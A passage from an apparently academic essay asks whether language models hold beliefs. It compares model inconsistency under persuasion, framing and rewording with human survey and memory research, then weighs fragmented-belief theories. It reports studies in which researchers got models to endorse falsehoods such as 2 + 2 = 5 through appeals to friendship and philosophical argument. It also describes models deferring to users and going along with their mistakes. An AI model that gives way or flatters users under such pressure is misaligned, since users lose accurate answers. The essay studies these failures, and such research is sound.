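A contradiction within one conversation is harder to attribute to two believers. In the study where models came to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, Sokol and colleagues also pressed them to deny that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. They wanted to know whether models have core beliefs, which so many other beliefs depend on that giving them up would force changes throughout the rest. A person can be certain that there are three coins in her pocket, but that belief isn't core, because little else depends on it.

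The researchers tested eight models in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model at first rejected the false claim. The researchers then appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model was only repeating its training data, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticized its habits of argument.

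All 16 models gave way on at least one path. The October models usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough. Some of the February models resisted those appeals and gave way only to philosophical arguments. The experimenters got them to admit that they couldn't check their own reasoning without relying on it, then argued that they therefore had no grounds for rejecting any particular claim, even 2 + 2 = 5.

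A model was counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or refused to take a position in at least one of five runs. A model that did either in only 10 percent of runs would be counted as giving way about 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The result therefore shows that at least one line of attack could make the models give way on these claims, which is what the researchers wanted to know about core beliefs. It doesn't show that the models had no beliefs about Spain or arithmetic, since a person can believe something and be talked out of it.

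### Persuasion, confidence and longer conversations

Models also change their answers in less adversarial settings. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions before and after another model tried to persuade them. When the persuader used information, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7 percent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 27.2 percent. The actions they chose changed in 43.3 and 37.8 percent of cases, respectively. In a separate test on political questions, Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its positions after reading long texts. Models that did their own research changed between 1.7 and 10.8 percent of their positions, which is small enough that much of it could be noise.

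Appeals to empathy changed GPT-5's position in 65.7 percent of cases, nearly as often as information did. If GPT-5 had been responding mainly to evidence, information should have changed its position far more often than empathy. This suggests that the pressure itself caused much of the change, although an appeal to empathy can be a legitimate reason in a moral dilemma.

The mathematics of advice gives a more exact standard. Suppose a model is 80 percent confident in one of two answers, and an independent adviser is right 70 percent of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3 if the adviser agrees and by 0.3 / 0.7 if the adviser disagrees:

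- agreement: odds of 4 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 9.33, or 90 percent confidence
- disagreement: odds of 4 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 1.71, or 63 percent confidence

The model should become less confident after disagreement but keep its answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, which violates Bayes' rule. The models also became more confident in their own answers, and more reluctant to change them, than the evidence warranted.

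Another 2025 study, *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, sets a weaker standard. It calls a model belief-consistent if, on average, the model does not back down more often when it is more confident. A model that backs down on 40 percent of its confident answers and 60 percent of its unsure ones meets this standard, and so does a stubborn model that backs down on 5 and 10 percent, respectively. A model with rates of 60 and 40 percent fails. The standard tests whether backing down follows confidence, regardless of how often the model backs down overall. Pal and colleagues found that it follows confidence only moderately.

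Confidence often weakens before an answer changes. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, tried different persuasive strategies on six models. When a model gave way, its stated confidence had started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fallen in each round. Models gave way much more readily when they started out less confident. This looks like a degree of belief weakening under pressure. But asking GPT-4o-mini for its confidence made it easier to persuade, so the measurement may have affected the result. Li (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, used models' confidence as they generated each response to make their answers more stable without losing accuracy.

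An answer can also change when nobody is arguing, simply because the text has grown. In most tests of this, the change may instead come from a mistake in the model's reasoning. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. For example, if a question asks for an even number and offers 2, 4, 6 and 8, a model that leans toward 4 has no reason to switch to 6 as it writes more. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics helped. The models with that training also made more logical errors, so a model can stick to a choice and still reason badly about it.

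### Revision, deference or play-acting?

A model that stops saying "Madrid" may have revised its belief because of evidence, but it may also have deferred to the user or started playing a role, neither of which requires its belief to change.

A researcher can test for revision by supplying evidence and then withdrawing it. Suppose a user shows the model what looks like an official notice that Spain has moved its capital to Barcelona, and the model changes its answer. If the user then proves that the notice was forged, a model that had relied on it should go back to answering Madrid. *ReviseQA*, a 2025 test by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, similarly adds and retracts information over several turns.

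To test for deference, the researcher keeps the evidence the same and changes what the user seems to want. For example, the user could say that a colleague believes Barcelona is the capital and ask whether the colleague is right. If the model answers "Barcelona" when the user holds that view but not when the colleague does, it is deferring to the user.

Play-acting should stop when the user says the game is over and asks for a plain answer, whereas a deferential model may keep agreeing as long as the user still seems to believe the claim. A practical question can also reveal whether the model has kept the original information. If it has agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain but tells the user to visit Madrid to see the Spanish parliament, it still has and uses that information. Ren and colleagues' test for lying makes a related comparison between a model's answers to neutral questions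 and what it says under pressure.

Probes could help, though their readings are hard to interpret. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study in which models that played historical figures kept their internal representations of truth largely intact, as an actor would. But *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that models can represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. Claims related to the conversation could switch in this way, but general facts mostly did not. A switch might mean that the model's belief has changed, or that the probe detects what is true within the story.

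Sokol and colleagues offered no evidence against the claims themselves, so their results cannot be explained by models changing their beliefs in response to evidence. Deference and play-acting can both explain them. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat, it explained day and night by a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. Both a believer and a storyteller would work out such consequences. The researchers told models not to merely entertain the false claim and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model could still pretend without saying so.

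### Do many believers remove the conflict?

If each conversation has its own believer, Gemini's forecasts about Taiwan do not show that any believer was incoherent. Smolin and Wilder found evidence that a model's degree of belief is partly specific to the instance, which gives some independent support to counting believers this way.

This reply can't explain conflicts within one instance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "iron" and then, a few lines later, "cobalt" to the same question about the periodic table, in one conversation and with no sign of a change of persona. If every contradiction like this one creates a new believer, no evidence could ever show that a believer is inconsistent. A changed answer should be attributed to a change of persona only when there is other evidence of that change, such as a broad shift in values or in the activations.

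The reply also makes beliefs short-lived. If the instance is the believer, a belief lasts no longer than the conversation, which may be a single question and answer. Schwitzgebel's stability condition is then hard to apply, but researchers can still do so by copying a conversation at any point, asking each copy a different question, and checking whether the answers are consistent.

Before anyone asked about Taiwan, the two conversations with Gemini could have been identical, with the same weights and no text. Gemini was already disposed to give either of the clashing forecasts, depending on the question, so on the dispositional account the conflict existed before there were two believers to hold the two views. The reply avoids this problem only if Gemini had no opinion about a blockade until someone asked, and each question led a new instance to form one. That is plausible for a forecast,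 which a person might also make up on the spot, but much less plausible for the capital of France, which instances of the same model name correctly whenever someone asks.

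## Are people inconsistent in the same ways?

People also make up some of their answers on the spot. Survey researchers and psychologists have spent decades measuring how much those answers depend on the way someone asks the question, and how often people fail to recall things they know.

### Wording, order and framing

In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment on a question about free speech. One random half of his sample said whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half said whether it should forbid them. Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, reports his result and two from a 1989 US survey:

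| Subject | Would not allow it | Would forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy (1941) | 75% | 54% |
| Marriage between black and white people (1989) | 32% | 19% |
| A speech by an admitted communist (1989) | 35% | 34% |

Nobody answered both versions, so Rugg did not observe anyone contradicting themselves. But he split the sample at random, so at least 21 percent of respondents (75 − 54) would have said no to both "allow" and "forbid."

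One explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsher. According to *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'*, people translate similar attitudes into answers differently depending on which of the two questions they are asked. If so, their attitudes stay the same and only their threshold for saying yes changes, much as weaker models needed a higher degree of belief before they would bet.

People's answers also depend on the order of the questions. In 1948, 37 percent of Americans said that the United States should admit communist reporters, compared with 73 percent of those who had first been asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated two other classic question-order experiments with 25,640 people in 12 countries. In their US Gallup sample, 65.0 percent supported legal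 abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children. Support fell to 54.8 percent among people who had just been asked about abortion in the case of a likely birth defect.

These shifts follow patterns. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50 percent of people called Bill Clinton honest when they rated him first, and 57 percent did when they rated him after Al Gore. Gore got 68 percent when he came first and 60 percent when he came second. But in both orders, about 22 percent of people gave the two men different ratings. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, notes that this share is nearly the same in both orders across 72 sets of human data. Kang tried the same test on a small model, Qwen3-4B, but could learn little from it, because the model gave one answer almost all its probability for 17 of 18 pairs of questions, and changing the labels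 on the options changed several of the results.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 disease problem is the best-known case of framing. In it, a disease will kill 600 people unless someone acts. One program would save 200 people for certain, and the other would have a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. With the options described this way, 72 percent chose the certain one. When the certain option was instead described as 400 people dying, 22 percent chose it. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* and found an effect about half as large. That is still a gap of nearly 30 percentage points if the two options are about equally popular overall.

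### Opinions that come and go

All these experiments compare different groups, but the political scientist Philip Converse used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He reported in 1964 that on a typical issue only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so.

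In the simplest version of his explanation, a share s of the public has a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random:

share on the same side twice = s + (1 − s) / 2

If the left side is 0.65, s is 0.30, so 70 percent of the people who answered had no opinion. This explanation predicts that answers four years apart should match about as well as answers two years apart. If people were slowly changing their minds, the answers four years apart should match less well. On the question of whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, Converse found that answers matched about equally well over both intervals.

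Others thought he had given people too little credit. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the instability. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that most people have many considerations about an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer from whichever come to mind. The wording and order of questions change the answer by bringing different considerations to mind. On this theory, a person whose answers change has many beliefs about an issue such as welfare, but no single opinion on it before the interviewer asks.

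### What people say and what they do

People sometimes give consistent answers but act differently. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to the same businesses, more than 90 percent of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who admitted the couple, so the mismatch could be between two people.

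In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel invents cases that remove this doubt. Juliet, a philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But her black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and an insightful comment from one of them surprises her more than it would from anyone else. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. The next morning he drives toward the bridge anyway, remembers the email when he sees the bridge, and does the same the day after.

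Philosophers disagree about what Juliet believes, but none of them suggests that she believes nothing. They have said that she believes in equality, that she does not, that she shifts back and forth, and that she believes in both equality and inequality at once. Schwitzgebel says she is in between believing in equality and not believing in it.

### Memory for one direction, and for half a word

The reversal curse has only a loose human counterpart. When people study pairs of unrelated words, they can usually recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. Michael Kahana showed in 2002 that a person who recalls a pair in one direction will nearly always recall it in the other. Recall is less symmetric for sequences such as the alphabet. Most people take longer to say which letter comes before P than which comes after it, and they often find the answer by starting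 a few letters earlier and reciting forward.

None of these human results resembles those of the fine-tuned GPT-3 models, which could recall almost nothing in reverse. GPT-5's much smaller gap between forward and reverse recall is more like the human one. The comparison is rough, because a person who studies a pair of words sees both at once and can rehearse them in either order. The nearest equivalent for a model may be a statement in the prompt, which models can easily reverse.

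Failures of recall are a closer match. In 1966 Roger Brown and David McNeill read students definitions of rare words such as "sextant". Students who felt that a word was on the tip of their tongue could often give its first letter or its number of syllables. The full word came to them later or when someone supplied it. In 1975 Harry Bahrick and colleagues found that more than 30 years after graduation, people could still pick out their high school classmates' faces about 90 percent of the time, but could name far fewer of them.

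People show something similar to the odd result in which models could produce a name but not choose it from a list. In experiments published in 1973, Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson had people study word pairs such as "glue" and "chair". Later the participants wrote down words that "table" brought to mind. Many wrote "chair" and then failed to recognize it as a word they had studied, but recalled it when they saw "glue". Nobody takes the failure to recognize "chair" as evidence that they had never learned it. What someone can retrieve depends on how well the cue fits the way they learned it.

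### Giving people and models the same test

Similar failures can have different causes, so it helps to give people and models the same test. In an early comparison, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported that models such as Chinchilla and PaLM 2, like people, judged arguments partly by whether the conclusion was believable. For example, people may accept "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, even though the argument is invalid. The models tended to make mistakes on the same kinds of problem as people.

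Survey questions gave the opposite result. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote 2,578 pairs of questions and collected 50 answers to each question from nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. Some pairs differed in ways known to change people's answers, such as using "forbid" instead of "allow" or reversing a list of options. Others differed only in typos or scrambled letters, which people ignore. No model reproduced all five human biases tested, and all nine changed their answers significantly in response to misspellings. Further training on human rankings made the Llama 2 models less sensitive to most of the changes that affect people and more sensitive to the typos.

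Rewording a question is less likely to sway people who are sure of their opinion. But in seven of the nine models, Tjuatja and colleagues found no link between how uncertain the model was and how much its answers changed. They took the human patterns from earlier research instead of testing people, so they could compare only the direction of the effects, not their size.

Later studies have found similar mismatches. People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, but Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models answering in English leaned toward "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models leaned strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no", including models that reason before they answer.

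The order of the answer options affects both people and models, but by different amounts. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analyzed 548 telephone experiments and found that people mostly favored the option they heard last, especially when the question was hard to follow. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes such effects in people as generally modest, but found that reversing the options moved the average answers of models built on the small Phi-3-mini by about a fifth of the scale.

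### Framing in newer models

In the most direct comparison, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles, worded as gains or losses and listed in either order. The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering, barely reacted to the wording or the order. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reacted strongly to both, more than the people did.

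Neither group of models chose much like people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, but its choices correlated with people's at only 0.42. The reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher average payoff, while people's choices correlated with that agent's at 0.14. Ge and colleagues had picked gambles that bring out how people differ from such an agent, so people would look more consistent on an ordinary set. When they compared open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning, the training seemed to account for most of the difference between the two groups.

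*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested only models that answer at once, using four stories like the disease problem. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time when the story was worded in terms of gains and 38 percent of the time when it was worded in terms of losses. Across the six models, this gap ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points. The gap was 19 points for decisions by students who had read at most one extra card of information. The sizes of the models' and students' gaps are not comparable, because the students always saw the gain stories first and the loss stories were on different topics.

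The effect of reading more before choosing varied by model. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap shrank from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so part of GPT-4.1's improvement may have come from the cards pushing it toward the safe option. Paraphrasing the stories alone moved one model's gap by as much as 50 points. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) likewise found a gain-loss effect in high-stakes advice across seven models, and the effect persisted when the questions were rewritten as ordinary conversation.

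A language model may show the same framing effect as people for a different reason. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120B on a framing problem. The model nearly always chose the sure option under both framings when nothing in the prompt hinted at an experiment, but it showed the usual effect when the prompt labeled the problem as an experiment. It may have learned from its training text how people behave in framing experiments and reproduced that behavior in response to the label. People don't need to know about framing effects to show them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study used one scenario for each kind of content.

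### Keeping a correction

People often notice when their answers clash, and some of the survey results reflect this. Stark and colleagues attribute the answers about reporters to a norm of evenhandedness. In their account, someone who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters sees that fairness requires America to admit Russian ones, and adjusts the second answer to match. Gemini did something similar when it gave consistent probabilities to questions asked in the same conversation.

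People and language models differ in what happens after they resolve an inconsistency. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) treats it as a basic property of opinion polling that, for many questions, a person who is asked again will repeat their answer, even after answering another question in between. A respondent who has worked out a view on foreign reporters may still hold it a month later. A model's weights do not change when it corrects itself, so it is as likely as before to make the same mistake in a new conversation. Some chatbots save notes between conversations, and developers can train a correction into the weights, but neither happens automatically when a model corrects itself.

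This difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether models have beliefs. Ben's correction lasts about a day. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, couldn't retain most corrections at all. He still remembered much of his early life and plainly had beliefs about it. Being unable to retain corrections limits which new beliefs a system can acquire and how long it can keep them, but it doesn't show whether the system already had beliefs when the conversation began.

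### "People do it too"

Defenders of belief in models can now answer the argument from inconsistency with an argument of their own:

1. People often give conflicting answers to equivalent questions.
2. People have beliefs.
3. So conflicting answers do not rule out having beliefs.

This argument is valid, and the evidence for its first premise is strong. It defeats any version of the argument from inconsistency that treats conflicting answers to two wordings of a question as enough to show that a speaker believes nothing.

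It does not follow that models have beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of inconsistency has a probability of 0.6 in a system with beliefs and 0.9 in a system without them. Finding it should multiply the odds of belief by 0.6 / 0.9, or two-thirds:

| | Odds before | Odds after | Probability of belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 1,000 to 1 | 667 to 1 | 99.9% |
| A model | 1 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 40% |

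If we conclude from the human experiments that believers are just as inconsistent as non-believers, the 0.6 rises to 0.9 and the odds stay where they were. For the model, the probability returns to 50 percent but goes no higher. The odds for a person start high because of other evidence. Each of us knows that we have beliefs ourselves, other people resemble us in body and upbringing, and their beliefs explain what they do as well as what they tell interviewers, as when Ben sees the closed bridge and turns the car around.

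Models learn from text that people wrote, including reports of psychology experiments, so they can pick up a human pattern of mistakes without whatever causes it in people. Making the same mistakes as people could raise the odds that models have beliefs if only believers made them.

The reply also covers only the failures that people share. It applies to framing, question order and facts on the tip of the tongue, but not to answers that change with a typo or a separator between examples. A defender has to explain those differently, perhaps as trouble reading the prompt, since a model takes in text as tokens and a person does not. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested hardly show the inconsistency, at least for gambles, so there is less to excuse in them than in people.

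Converse's work makes the comparison with people less helpful to defenders. He concluded that many of his respondents gave changing answers because they had no opinion on the issue, not because beliefs are ordinarily untidy. These respondents still had beliefs about plenty of other things. By that standard, Gemini's conflicting forecasts about Taiwan are evidence against its having an opinion on that question, but not against its having beliefs about others.

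## Does the idea of fragmented belief fit language models?

Someone who gives conflicting answers may have no opinion, or she may have two and rely on each in different situations. David Lewis described his own beliefs this way in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He once held three beliefs that could not all be true: that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railroad nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

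In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines how someone with these beliefs would behave. When a stranger on Nassau Street asks this person which way is north, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the tracks. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the tracks are parallel, and he gets from one to the other by walking at right angles to them. Egan argues that attributing a single, inconsistent set of beliefs to this person predicts the wrong behavior, because he never acts as if Princeton had an impossible shape. He always acts on a consistent map of the town, though not always the same one.

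Lewis concluded that his beliefs were fragmented, so that they appeared "now as one consistent corpus, now as another". Belief is fragmented when it consists of separate bodies of information, each available for some purposes or in response to some cues, but not others. In one of Lewis's fragments, the street and the tracks both run north–south, and in the other they both run east–west. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of belief to an atlas from which we choose the map we need.

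Fragments can also explain failures that involve no contradiction. Egan's character Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." No single degree of belief predicts both responses. In another example, a power cut stops a film on television, and the viewer goes upstairs to check email on a computer. The viewer knew the computer needed the same electricity but didn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

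To describe someone's fragmented beliefs, we need to say when each fragment is active as well as what it contains. A second person could have Lewis's two maps but use each one when Lewis would use the other. Knowing the time and place may not be enough to tell which fragment is active. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described a chess player who plays shrewdly but can't explain how. In Egan's version, the player gives his classmates sincere but terrible advice while winning his own game, so his moves and his advice draw on different information at the same moment.

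### Access tables

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) use an access table, which lists the information a person has available in each kind of situation. In their example, Jack rarely sees his neighbor Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she is the person in 23-H, but he can't come up with her name when asked who lives there.

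It is hard to say whether Jack believes that Ogden lives in 23-H. If he does, we would expect him to be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, neither. Elga and Rayo reject the suggestion that he has no belief until he hears her name and then quickly forms one. They argue that something about Jack beforehand must explain why the answer comes to him so easily, and that a description of his mind without it would omit his memories.

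An invented language model could have the same trouble with the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. This access table is only an illustration:

| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Asked where Oasis played their first gig | It was at the Boardwalk |
| Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk | Nothing relevant |
| Asked which band, with four bands to choose from | It was Oasis |
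| Asked which band, with time to think | It was Oasis |

One rule may explain all four rows, namely that the information is available whenever the text contains "Oasis", even if the list of options or the model's own thinking put it there, and unavailable when the text mentions only the club. If so, a model asked to correct an article that says Oasis played their first gig in London should spot the mistake. It should also leave Oasis out of a short history of the Boardwalk if it has to write one without thinking first.

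An access table doesn't specify how the information is stored. Elga and Rayo compare this to a customer who wants a book quickly and doesn't care whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand. Following Schwitzgebel, they ascribe a belief to someone if the whole table predicts enough of the behavior typical of that belief. They reject the idea that being available in at least one row is enough for information to count as a belief. By their standard, the invented model can reasonably be said to believe that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk.

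### Separate stores, or no stores

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, make the bolder claim that fragments are separate stores in the human mind. On their view, the mind removes contradictions within a store but tolerates them between stores, and it can keep copies of one belief in several stores. New information usually changes only one store at a time. Which store is active depends largely on a person's surroundings. Someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a cafe will recall its meaning faster if something reminds her of the cafe.

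Part of their evidence is a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, in which people read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. One message reported oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire began, and a later message said there had been none. Ninety percent of the people who read the correction still referred to these materials when answering questions, for example by blaming toxic fumes on burning paint. Yet more than 90 percent could recall the correction when asked about it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that people stored the report and the correction separately, and that the kind of question determined which they used.

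If minds or models have separate stores, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other. They could train a model on sentences such as "Oasis played their first gig at the Hacienda", always with the band first, and then ask which band first played at the Boardwalk. If the model still answers "Oasis", it has kept the old fact in the direction from venue to band. That would fit the two separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues seemed to find in models trained to overcome the reversal curse.

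Even so, a failure to access information doesn't show that there are two stores. Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit they have no idea how to distinguish a badly organized store from a poor method of searching it. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* likewise separates fragmentation from a rival approach that explains limited access by how a thinker processes representations. When thinking lets a model find the name "Oasis", the model may have reached another fragment or searched the same one for longer.

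Schwitzgebel's in-between belief doesn't require any stores. His character Ellen sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when she is talking about a man. He also describes forgetting an old telephone number. At first he could recite it, later he needed a prompt, and eventually he may only be able to pick it out from a list. He doesn't stop believing that it was his number at any particular moment. The invented model resembles him at one of the middle stages, since it can pick Oasis from a list but can't produce the name unaided.

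Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, object that "in-between belief" groups together cases with different causes. Someone who has half forgotten a friend's name still has the belief but has trouble retrieving it. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Antonio, feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend religion in debates. Moore and Botterill think he has two conflicting beliefs. When Ben drives toward the closed bridge, he may be acting out of habit. They argue that a representationalist can explain what went wrong in each case, whereas a dispositionalist only describes the behavior.

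This disagreement is narrower than it looks. Schwitzgebel welcomes research into why someone's dispositions are mixed, and he accepts that a representational approach will be more useful in some contexts. He denies only that finding the cause would reveal what the person "really" believes. Moore and Botterill allow that this question may have no clear answer in some cases. Their distinction between a blocked memory and two conflicting beliefs is still useful for language models, because the two call for different tests.

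They also argue that most beliefs have no typical pattern of behavior. A woman who believes it is 6:30 a.m. may go back to sleep or jump out of bed, depending on whether she has a train to catch. The belief that Napoleon died on St. Helena leads most people to do almost nothing, except say so if they are asked and want to be informative. Beliefs about the first gigs of rock bands are similar. If answering a quiz question is nearly the whole pattern of behavior for such a belief, then a model that answers correctly has nearly the whole belief, and that standard seems too easy to meet.

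A dispositionalist can reply that the pattern includes inferences. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St. Helena will reject a story in which he dies in Paris, and will doubt a guide in Paris who claims to show the bed he died in. Researchers can check whether a model does the same. Schwitzgebel's later essay *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* defends a demanding standard for people, on which someone who endorses a claim doesn't fully believe it unless they generally act and react accordingly. The reply works less well for beliefs with few interesting consequences, which include beliefs about many of the facts used to test language models.

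### The triviality objection

If a researcher can invent a new fragment for every prompt, fragmentation explains nothing, because it fits any behavior. Norby presses this objection in *Against fragmentation*. The theory holds that people act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But the theory's only account of an active fragment is that it guides what someone does. So the theory amounts to saying that people act on a belief whenever they are disposed to act on it. Psychologists could discover what brings each belief to mind, but Norby thinks those discoveries would then explain the behavior by themselves.

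A more modest theory might be that people act on each of their beliefs in at least some situations. Norby replies that the same is true of things they don't believe. If a friend complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, a listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may talk as if it were rather than correct him. A chatbot that goes along with a user's mistake may be doing the same.

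Norby also doubts that fragments correspond to anything in human memory. A picture of an octopus can bring facts about octopuses to mind without any facts about spiders, even though the brain seems to store its knowledge of animals in one system. The letters "Sal" may be enough to remind someone of the capital of Oregon. If each memory has its own cues, the boundaries between fragments will not match the divisions in memory that psychologists have found.

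Elga and Rayo recognize the danger and want the situations in an access table to be fine-grained enough to account for as much behavior as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. For example, ten wordings of a yes-or-no question have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers. A table with a row for each wording can match all of them. So can a table with two rows, if the researcher sorts the wordings after seeing the answers, putting every "yes" in one row and every "no" in the other. But if a rule sorts the wordings in advance and each row allows a single answer, two rows can match only 2² = 4 patterns, and random answers would fit the table about 0.4 percent of the time.

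An explanation by fragments therefore has real content if it meets four conditions:

1. A few fragments account for many answers.
2. The answers that come from each fragment are coherent.
3. Some known cue predicts which fragment will be active.
4. The explanation correctly predicts answers on tasks that the researcher had not yet tried.

Meeting these conditions would also answer Norby's worry that the explanation comes entirely from cues. When Lewis boards the train, his answers about north, the street and the tracks change together. A theory that groups these beliefs into maps predicts this, but a list of cues for each separate belief does not. Schwarz finds fragmentation models promising but calls them a crude simplification, so we shouldn't expect any real believer's beliefs to divide perfectly into fragments.

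The conditions don't separate belief from going along with a claim, since a pretense can also be coherent and have a predictable cue. Elga and Rayo's standard for belief helps tell the two apart in people, because the listener stops treating the tooth as gold once the conversation is over. It helps less with an instance of a language model, which may not exist outside the conversation.

### Testing the failures of language models

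Reversal comes closest to meeting the conditions. Two rows cover thousands of facts, and the cue is whether the prompt contains the part of the fact that came first in the source text. This cue predicts very well when GPT-3 fine-tuned on invented celebrities succeeds or fails. It also explains why the gap between directions disappeared when Calderon and colleagues offered a list of options, since the list put the missing name in the prompt. Coherence is not a problem, because an empty row can't contradict anything.

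The cue explains less about GPT-5. On facts it had encoded, GPT-5 failed 17.1 percent of direct questions and 26 percent of reverse ones. At those rates, it would fail about 43 times on 100 questions of each kind, and direction would account for only about 9 of those failures, or a fifth. The cue also failed to help the small models that Lin and colleagues trained with descriptions first, which couldn't pick the right name from a list even with the description in the prompt.

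Most of the inconsistency under paraphrase does not fit the idea of fragmented belief. To explain GPT-4.1's changing answers on SimpleQA by fragments, a researcher would need some feature of the wording that predicts which answer the model will give. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing on recall, which suggests that no simple feature predicts the answer. Without such a feature, the researcher is assigning answers to fragments only after seeing them, and it is simpler to say that the model has no settled answer.

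Changes of framing are better candidates for fragmented belief, because researchers know the cue beforehand. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option far more often when a story was about gains than when it was about losses. Models also often changed their verdict on a moral dilemma when a different person told the story. To show that a fragment lies behind each verdict, researchers would have to check that the model's other judgments fit it. For instance, a model that blames the narrator's sister should also advise the sister to apologize.

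Fragmented belief does not explain the early failures with negation. It explains why Lewis gave different answers in different places, but BERT gave the same answer with or without "not".

Conflicting probabilities are harder to classify. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent one state of mind by several sets of degrees of belief, each tied to a different kind of choice. Gemini's forecasts about Taiwan could come from one fragment that gives a blockade or quarantine a 35 percent chance and another that gives it 12 percent (100 − 88). But positing a separate fragment for each answer doesn't yet explain the answers. If the fragments are real, they should affect other forecasts too. For example, Gemini should predict higher insurance costs for ships near Taiwan in the conversation where it gave 35 percent than in the one where its answer implied 12 percent.

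These conflicts also have no reliable cue. A tendency to agree with whatever claim is in the prompt would provide one, but it did not fit all of Imel and Qi's results.

A mismatch between what a probe detects and what the model answers is not in itself a sign of fragmentation. Information belongs in an access table only if the model uses it for something, and a probe alone can't show that. Friedman and Duede's warning also applies, since a probe trained in one context may detect only the fragment active in that context.

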